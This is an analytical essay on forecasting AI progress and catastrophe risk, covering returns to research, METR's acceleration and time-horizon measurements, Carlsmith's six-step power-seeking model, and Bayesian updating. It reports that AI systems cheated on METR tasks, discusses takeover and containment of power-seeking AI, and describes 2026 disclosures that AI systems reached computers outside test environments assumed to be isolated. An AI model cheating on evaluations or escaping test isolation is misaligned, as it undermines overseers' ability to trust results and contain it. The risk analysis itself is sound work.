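AI that speeds up research will produce better AI, but progress accelerates by itself only if research speeds up faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and its output rises in line with software efficiency, growth speeds up when r is above 1, stays steady when r is 1, and slows down when r is below 1. In the simplest case, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling take 11% less time than the last, and an r of 0.8 makes it take 19% more.

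Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They concluded that automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one. Kwa's ranges for α and β imply an r between about 0.1 and 1.2 for labour alone. He also assumes that automation rises more slowly than software efficiency, so for every combination of values in his ranges, software progress would eventually slow down if computing power and staff stopped growing. His date of 2032 therefore requires companies to keep buying many more computers, but it doesn't require software progress to sustain itself.

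Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got about 2.6 with one model and about zero with another, which allowed for experiments needing more computing power as the best AI systems get larger.

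The table shows how much research output would rise if labour increased while computing power stayed the same, assuming labour starts with a quarter of the total weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 2.6 | 14 | 110 |
| 1 (Kwa) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu's second model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

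Kwa and Lifland disagreed about whether to set the elasticity at 1 or 0.87. Lifland objected that with an elasticity of 1, unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa replied that the choice hardly affects the date, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters. The two middle rows of the table support Kwa, but the top and bottom rows, which come from the same data, differ by a factor of 14 for a hundredfold increase in labour.

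METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for the acceleration directly, using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR added that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that the earlier growth used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

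Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of this result puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. But the forum user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

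OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. However, most of the period since August 2025 came before OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI agents elevenfold between May and October.

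Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we can't infer the labour share or the uplift from that alone. Kwa's formula gives a pace about 1.9 times as fast if staff really are twelve times as productive and the labour share is a quarter, but also if the uplift is 3.6 and the share is a half. The difference matters because another tenfold increase in labour would speed up research 1.8 times in the first case and 3.2 times in the second. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times during the investigation.

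### Are forecasters measuring the right things?

The measured time horizon of a single system can depend heavily on how testers score it. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the system cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months. More data would not settle which estimate to use, because the choice depends partly on what should count as completing a task.

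Sampling error adds to the problem. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

The critics' larger complaint is that the tests don't resemble real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and that the tasks all involve software. Lee adds that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

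Naam tried to measure the difference between benchmark results and performance at work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

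Part of this gap comes from how METR measures a task's length. It times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a three- or fourfold gap would remain.

A constant gap also wouldn't necessarily change the forecasts. Lifland set his target for the superhuman coder as high as ten years partly because he expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones, so adding a delay for Naam's gap to his forecast would count part of the gap twice. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious because, if he is right, forecasters are using the wrong growth rate. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. Hanania accepts in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that such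 graphs can mislead.

The growth rate seems to depend on the success rate required, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to these figures, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. The calculation is rough, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it suggests that AI was quickly getting better at long tasks but still failing at many short ones. Naam's criticism would then apply mainly to forecasts that depend on AI being reliable.

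Company data have their own bias, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate will understate AI's progress if researchers give it harder tasks as it improves, and overstate it if they learn to delegate only the tasks it is good at.

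Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. Newsroom America reports that AI systems had to design new evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

This uneven progress is a problem for Kwa's second equation. On a logistic curve, getting from 90% automation to 99% takes only slightly more growth, on a logarithmic scale, than getting from 50% to 90%. That is reasonable if the last tasks are much like the earlier ones. But companies can train AI most easily on tasks that a computer can check, so the last tasks may be those that depend on judgement, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Going from 90% to 99% could then take far longer than the curve implies. Kwa could not have found this by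 varying v, because v stretches or compresses the whole curve without changing its shape.

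## Which parameters decide estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Even if we knew when AI research would be automated, we wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe is. To estimate that, forecasters usually list the steps that would lead to one, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. There are no past cases to count, so every probability is a judgement. Multiplying them adds further assumptions, which are easier to overlook.

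### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely people are to lose control of the world to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that can plan, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it.

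Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and he estimates the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked about the same steps in a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compared their answers from May 2023 with his own.

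| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
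| 6. That loss destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He gave only the new total in the note announcing the change, but modest changes to a few steps would have been enough. For example, raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 50% and step 4 from 65% to 82% gives 10.1%. Faster AI progress would not have been enough if it affected only step 1, because the total would be only 7.9% even if the relevant AI systems were certain to arrive by 2070.

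Halving the probability of any one step halves the total, so the estimate depends most on the steps whose plausible values differ by the largest factor. The superforecasters thought the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did, and their product for those steps is twice his. Their product for the last three is about fifty times lower than his. Step 5 accounts for a factor of eight, which makes it the parameter that most needs research. Step 6 accounts for a factor of 2.4, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics, so evidence may never settle it.

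### What multiplying leaves out

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given that". People make mistakes when they estimate the terms. Step 5, for example, is the probability that humanity loses control, given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who estimates it with today's AI systems in mind will probably give too low a figure. But Carlsmith points out that such damage might lead governments to ban some systems and agree on new rules, which would make step 5 less likely.

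People may also be reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. If each of the six steps has a 95% chance, the total is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 26%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six steps was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Some of the gap may be a statistical effect instead, since the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians.

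Uncertainty about the steps causes a further problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a probability of 60%, which makes the total 4.7%. The forecaster then admits to being unsure, and decides that each step's true probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average for each step is still 60%. If the steps are independent, these are the possible totals:

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Chance of this | Risk of catastrophe |
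|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 0.7% or less |
| 3 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 2% | 53.1% |

The mean is still 4.7% because of a few very dangerous combinations, but the median has fallen to 2.0%, and the risk is below 3% in about two thirds of cases.

If the probabilities of all six steps are high or low together, because they depend on a single unknown such as how hard it is to control a capable system, the risk is either 0.07% or 53.1%, with a mean of 26.6%. The forecaster's view of each step hasn't changed, but the estimate is nearly six times as high as before. The assumption of independence therefore matters as much as any of the six numbers, and here it makes the risk look lower.

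Carlsmith's steps are probably connected. If AI improves very quickly, developers will have less time to make it safe and governments will have less time to react to early failures, so several steps become more likely at once. Other connections make later steps less likely, as when an alarming failure makes people more careful. The two kinds probably don't cancel out exactly, but nobody has measured either.

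### Is the risk probably below 3%?

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It had put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if general-purpose AI is invented. One entrant, a health economist, argued that most people had overestimated the risk because they ignored their uncertainty about each step leading to a catastrophe.

The economist surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, using questions based on Carlsmith's steps. A computer then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper on why we see no sign of alien civilizations. That paper argued that even if a calculation predicts many civilizations on average, there can still be a good chance that none exist.

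The simulated risks had a mean of about 9.6%. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The economist concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave a headline estimate of 1.6%.

That headline figure depends on the choice of average. It is the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which for 5,000 results is the 5,000th root of the product of their odds. Forecasters often use this average to combine several people's estimates of the same event, and it has a good record for that purpose, but it isn't the right number for a bet. In the example where all six steps move together, a catastrophe would happen in about 266 of every 1,000 such worlds, yet the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of only 2.8%. One reader made this objection with a similar example about coins. The economist replied that any single average hides the shape of the distribution,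 which was the essay's main point.

The distribution is useful if research could show whether the risk is low or high in time to act. A fund that has to decide before then should use the ordinary mean, 9.6%.

Even that mean depends on treating the steps as independent, because the computer mixed different people's answers. After a reader raised this problem, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead. The mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. The economist didn't think this invalidated the method, given how uncertain everything else was. But mixing the answers had almost halved the mean, a larger effect than most changes to a single step would have. Neither calculation shows whether the steps are actually connected, since a respondent's answers may be correlated just because that person is pessimistic about everything.

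The essay dealt with parameter uncertainty and largely left structural uncertainty for later, although the economist acknowledged that it mattered. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe needs six things to happen, so one low probability is enough to make the overall estimate low. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, instead treated catastrophe as the default and listed what would have to go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has a 60% chance, the same arithmetic gives a risk of 95.3%. A critic of the economist's essay expected that a survey based on such a list would overestimate the risk just as badly. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers toward low estimates, because it asks how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

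The six steps also leave out some routes to the same outcome. At a 2023 workshop on the model, participants pointed out that AI systems might gain power legally, through work that people gave them, without doing a trillion dollars of damage. The economist noted that the model considers only one AI system. If ten systems each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 18%.

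The economist's second model, from 2023, changed the structure by adding time. It treats the future as a race between a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a nuclear war. By the survey's median dates, the solution would come in 2060, slightly too late to prevent a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057. But the dates are uncertain, so the solution sometimes comes first. For example, if the catastrophe is expected in 2055 and the solution in 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the solution comes first 36% of the time.

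Adding time lowered the estimated risk from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The total risk of disaster fell by less, because in some cases another disaster happened first. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the solution removes the risk completely, which makes the future look safer than a partial or temporary solution would. If the two dates in the example have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because faster AI progress brings both forward, the solution comes first only 21% of the time.

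### When the argument itself may be wrong

A forecaster can add steps and connections, but the resulting model may still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very low estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

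A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

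A one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many wrong papers are never retracted. A physical model can also omit something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

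The paper's main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion a year, using an argument with about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far higher than the reported risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was lower still, so a mistake in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

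*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that have to judge dangerous experiments, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. Ord and colleagues recommend making such a claim more believable by adding independent arguments, so that one can still hold if another fails.

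They say the correction barely changes a moderate estimate, moving 10% to perhaps 10.001%. This is true if the argument behind the estimate is very likely to be sound. Arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments about colliders, so the correction can be large, and it can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an argument about AI is badly wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is. An estimate of 0.2% then rises to about 1.6%, while an estimate of 10% falls to 8.5%. The 30% and the 5% are guesses too, but leaving them out means assuming that the argument is certainly right.

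### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. AI has no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from, so they regard the probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

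They support this with results from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

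We can't use a good track record to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare risk without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

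They object partly on political grounds. Rules that restrict AI development burden people who may reasonably doubt the danger, so a government owes those people a better justification than a guess. They don't object to forecasting AI milestones, or to companies using risk estimates privately. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

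A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim elsewhere in the essay that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that a policy should do well whether the risk is high or negligible. Carlsmith had similarly argued in his report that our actions express bets about the future even if we make no explicit forecast. A government that does nothing is betting that the risk is low or that nothing useful can be done yet.

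Both sides are partly right, and how much a government needs an estimate of the risk depends on the decision it faces. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values the loss from the catastrophe at $10 trillion (which is far too little for human extinction).

| Cost of the rule | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Median superforecaster (0.38%) | Median AI expert (3%) |
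|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $10 billion | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| $50 billion | 5% | Reject | Reject |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, but they lead to different choices only for the middle rule. For the other two, officials could stop arguing about the probability and study whether the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, an assumption that is just as unverified. If officials can't defend even a rough range of probabilities, they can still compare policies across scenarios.

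A second reader pointed out that an estimate of AI risk includes a guess about what companies and governments will do to prevent a catastrophe. If forecasters give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, a government that cites it as a reason not to regulate will make the figure too low, however skilled the forecasters are. Forecasters who want to help with policy should therefore give at least two estimates, one with the policy and one without it.

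### Models of more limited harms

Some researchers have turned to harms that are common enough to measure. In December 2025 a team led by the French nonprofit SaferAI published quantitative models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. The models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

The researchers got these inputs partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. They also had language models play the part of experts. Both groups judged what an AI system's score on cybersecurity tests would mean for a real attack. A simulation then combined their estimates, including the uncertainty.

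These models are also sensitive to their inputs because they multiply them. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the expected harm roughly doubles, and if it raises each by 50%, the harm is five times as large. Converting a test score into a change in real attacks is the weakest step, for the same reason that benchmark time horizons may not match performance at work. The simulated experts' estimates need particular caution because twenty copies of one language model have learned from the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

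Even so, this approach's predictions are much easier to test than estimates of a takeover, because cyberattacks happen every day. In a few years, researchers will be able to compare the predicted increase with the actual one. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar test for models of catastrophic risk, checking whether they also correctly predict smaller, more common accidents.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that they had wrongly assumed some test environments were isolated, and that AI systems had reached computers outside the tests. The developers had not verified the isolation, and their assumption proved optimistic about the risk of harm.

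The flawed-argument formula shows how much such an assumption can lower a risk estimate. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of harming outsiders as long as the environment is isolated. If 1% of environments have a fault and a fault leads to harm one time in ten, the true risk is about one in a thousand. If developers run a hundred tests in the same environment, the risks also aren't independent, because the tests share any fault it has.

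Escaping from a badly configured test is far easier than taking power from humanity, so the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step can't be estimated from these incidents. They are still relevant, because his critics and supporters disagree most about whether people could contain a misaligned system. In the economist's survey, respondents who considered themselves experts gave people about a one-in-four chance of containing it, and the others gave them a roughly even chance. The superforecasters put the fifth step at 5%, which implies that people would almost always succeed. Anyone who holds that view partly because they expect developers to keep dangerous systems isolated now has a reason to raise the 5%, though perhaps not by much if the disclosures also lead developers to check their environments properly.

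## How should an assumed value be revised as evidence arrives?

Someone who agrees that the disclosures should raise a 5% estimate still has to decide by how much. The same problem comes up whenever new evidence bears on an assumed value, and it is easiest to solve when people can measure the parameter.

### Combining an old estimate with a new measurement

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI time horizons double about every 6 months, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. A new study then estimates a doubling time of 4 months, with a standard error of 1 month. The forecaster can combine the two estimates using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. If the forecaster's uncertainty and the study's error are both normally distributed, the revised mean is a weighted average, calculated with the same formula used to shrink the wind farm estimates. The study's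 estimate gets a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 1²), or 69%, because it is more precise than the forecaster's original estimate. The revised doubling time is 6 + 0.69 × (4 − 6), or 4.6 months, so seven doublings take about 32 months instead of 42.

The forecaster should also be more certain than before. If s is the prior's standard deviation and e is the measurement's standard error, the formula that Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, set out for their students gives

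revised standard deviation = 1/√(1/s² + 1/e²)

In the example this is 0.83 months.

The prior's standard deviation matters as much as its mean. If the forecaster had claimed to know the doubling time to within 0.3 months, the same study would have moved the estimate only from 6 to 5.8 months. An overconfident forecaster therefore revises the estimate slowly even when applying the formula correctly.

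### Measurements that should count for less

A standard error usually covers only random error. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) also allow for bias in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. They shift each measurement by its expected bias, then increase its variance to reflect their uncertainty about how large the bias is.

Suppose the study of doubling times relied on a company's staff judging their own progress. The forecaster thinks this made the doubling time look about 1 month too short, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Correcting for this bias raises the measurement from 4 months to 5, and its standard error from 1 month to √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 months.

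| Evidence | Weight on the evidence | Revised doubling time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, no bias | 69% | 4.6 months | 0.83 |
| One study, allowing for bias | 41% | 5.6 months | 1.15 |
| 100 studies averaging 4 months, ignoring bias | nearly 100% | 4.0 months | 0.10 |
| The same 100 studies, allowing for a shared bias | 50% | 5.5 months | 1.06 |

The last two rows show why more data may not help. Averaging a hundred studies with the same fault removes most of the random error but none of the bias, so a forecaster who ignores the bias becomes almost certain of a value that may be wrong. A forecaster who knew the exact size of the bias could correct the measurement by that amount and wouldn't need to give it less weight.

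Selection also causes bias. If a company measures the doubling time in several ways and publishes only the shortest result, that result will usually be too short, for the same reason that the most promising wind farm tends to fall short of its forecast. Readers seldom know how many results a company left out, so they have to allow for a range of possible biases.

Turner and colleagues tried their method of adjusting for bias on eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one was a randomized trial, and the studies differed in doses and patients. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance, so the treatment appeared slightly more effective, but the estimate was much less certain. Reviewers more often exclude the weakest studies than adjust for bias, which discards evidence and leaves any bias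 in the remaining studies uncorrected.

The size of each bias was a matter of opinion, however, and someone who dislikes a result can decide that it was badly biased. Settling the allowance for bias before seeing the result helps prevent this. Turner and colleagues also separate rigour, meaning how well a study measured what it set out to measure, from relevance, meaning how close that is to what the decision-maker needs to know. Different people can judge the two. A coding benchmark, for example, might be rigorous but not very relevant to office work.

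### Can anyone predict the next revision?

A forecaster who has revised the estimate to 4.6 months should expect the next unbiased measurement to be 4.6 months on average. That measurement may raise or lower the estimate, but nobody should be able to predict which.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. He called a series of forecasts weakly efficient if neither its errors nor its revisions are correlated with its past revisions. The test takes successive forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year, and estimates λ in

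this revision = α + λ × previous revision + error

λ is zero if forecasters use new information fully and positive if they use it too slowly. Suppose the evidence justifies cutting an estimate from 6 months to 4 at once, but the forecaster closes only half the remaining gap with each revision. The estimate falls to 5, then 4.5, then 4.25, and λ is one half. Anyone who noticed the pattern could double the first cut and get to 4 immediately.

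Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. If the forecasts had been efficient, only about half of the correlations should have been positive. The tests may not have been fully independent, since forecasts of related quantities tend to go wrong together, but chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The repeated cuts to forecasts of British productivity and Korean fertility seem to follow the same pattern.

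One explanation is psychological. Nordhaus wrote that "we tend to break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had found a pattern that could arise if forecasters avoid large, rapid changes to their forecasts because such changes look inconsistent.

Another explanation applies only to averages. If ten forecasters each cut their estimate from 6 months to 4 in a single step, one forecaster per month, their average falls predictably by 0.2 every month, although none of them moved gradually. In *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2013) examined almost 190,000 individual forecasts for 36 countries and found much less smoothing in them than in the averages. A critic therefore can't tell from a group's average forecast alone how slowly its members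 reacted.

People can also revise too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the uncertainty of a probability forecast p as p(1 − p), and its movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates correctly, the movement until the answer is known should on average equal the initial uncertainty. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

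Augenblick and Rabin applied this measure to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. This needn't contradict Nordhaus. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows the daily news might therefore change their mind too often and still respond too little to a major surprise.

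### How many revisions does it take to tell?

A good forecaster can revise a forecast several times in the same direction by chance. If each revision is equally likely to be up or down, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight, and six in a row one time in 32.

Longer runs are quite likely if the revisions are lopsided. Suppose that each month an estimate has a 90% chance of rising by 0.1 and a 10% chance of falling by 0.9. The average revision is zero, so the forecasts are efficient, but there is a 39% chance of nine rises in a row. Dovern and colleagues found some of this pattern in growth forecasts, where downward revisions were rarer than upward ones but larger. Counting rises and falls can therefore mislead, so it is better to check whether the average revision is close to zero.

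Estimating Nordhaus's correlation also takes a fair amount of data. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n pairs of revisions has a standard error of about 1/√n. Ten revisions give nine pairs, so the standard error is 0.33 and an observed correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance. With 26 revisions, or 25 pairs, the standard error is 0.2, and 0.5 would be good evidence that the forecasts are revised too slowly. An agency that publishes twice a year needs thirteen years to make that many revisions. Analysts usually pool forecasts of many events instead, but if one recession caused most of the revisions, they have less independent evidence than they appear to.

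Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 for their test, which would take about a dozen questions that each start at 50% and run until the answer is known. They also show that a series of estimates of a quantity, such as a doubling time, can never prove a mistake on its own, because some kind of evidence would always have justified the series.

The check is possible if the forecaster states a standard deviation with each estimate, because the average squared revision should equal the average fall in variance. In the first example, the variance fell from 2.25 to 0.69, so a typical revision would be √1.56, or about 1.2 months. The actual revision was 1.4 months. If the forecaster repeatedly revised the estimate by four months, the stated uncertainty would be too small.

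### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

People react more slowly to bad news if they never wrote down what they were assuming. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), an organization's unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions its leaders had forgotten they were making. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND had developed a method for finding these assumptions while helping the US Army plan thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder et al., 1993) describes the method's five steps and illustrates several of them with the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the offshore Troll gas field.

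1. List the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they failed. Shell was assuming that gas prices would stay at the level they had held for nearly ten years.
2. Ask what could make each one fail during the life of the plan. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would bring prices down.
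3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. Shell's planners named some Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.
4. Look for shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption fails. Shell had little influence over Soviet politics. But it was also assuming that oil prices would stay high, and it began developing a cleaner petrol that it could sell for more even if they fell.
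5. Look for hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying oil fields and other companies at high prices. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

In the second step, planners consider only what could happen, so they don't need to agree on a forecast. But they do need to notice the assumption first. Of the 23 assumptions that RAND found behind the Army's plans, eight were implicit, including the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work.

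An organization can't take every precaution immediately. To decide which ones can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the precaution takes. The government that needs 30 months to prepare for a 2,048-hour time horizon faces this choice with today's best system at 16 hours. If the doubling time is 4.6 months, 30 months is 6.5 doublings, so the government could wait until the horizon reaches about 23 hours. If the doubling time is one standard deviation shorter, at 3.8 months, it should have started at about 8 hours. The government should therefore probably start now, at least with the cheap preparations, because the horizon may already have passed the point at which it needed to start.

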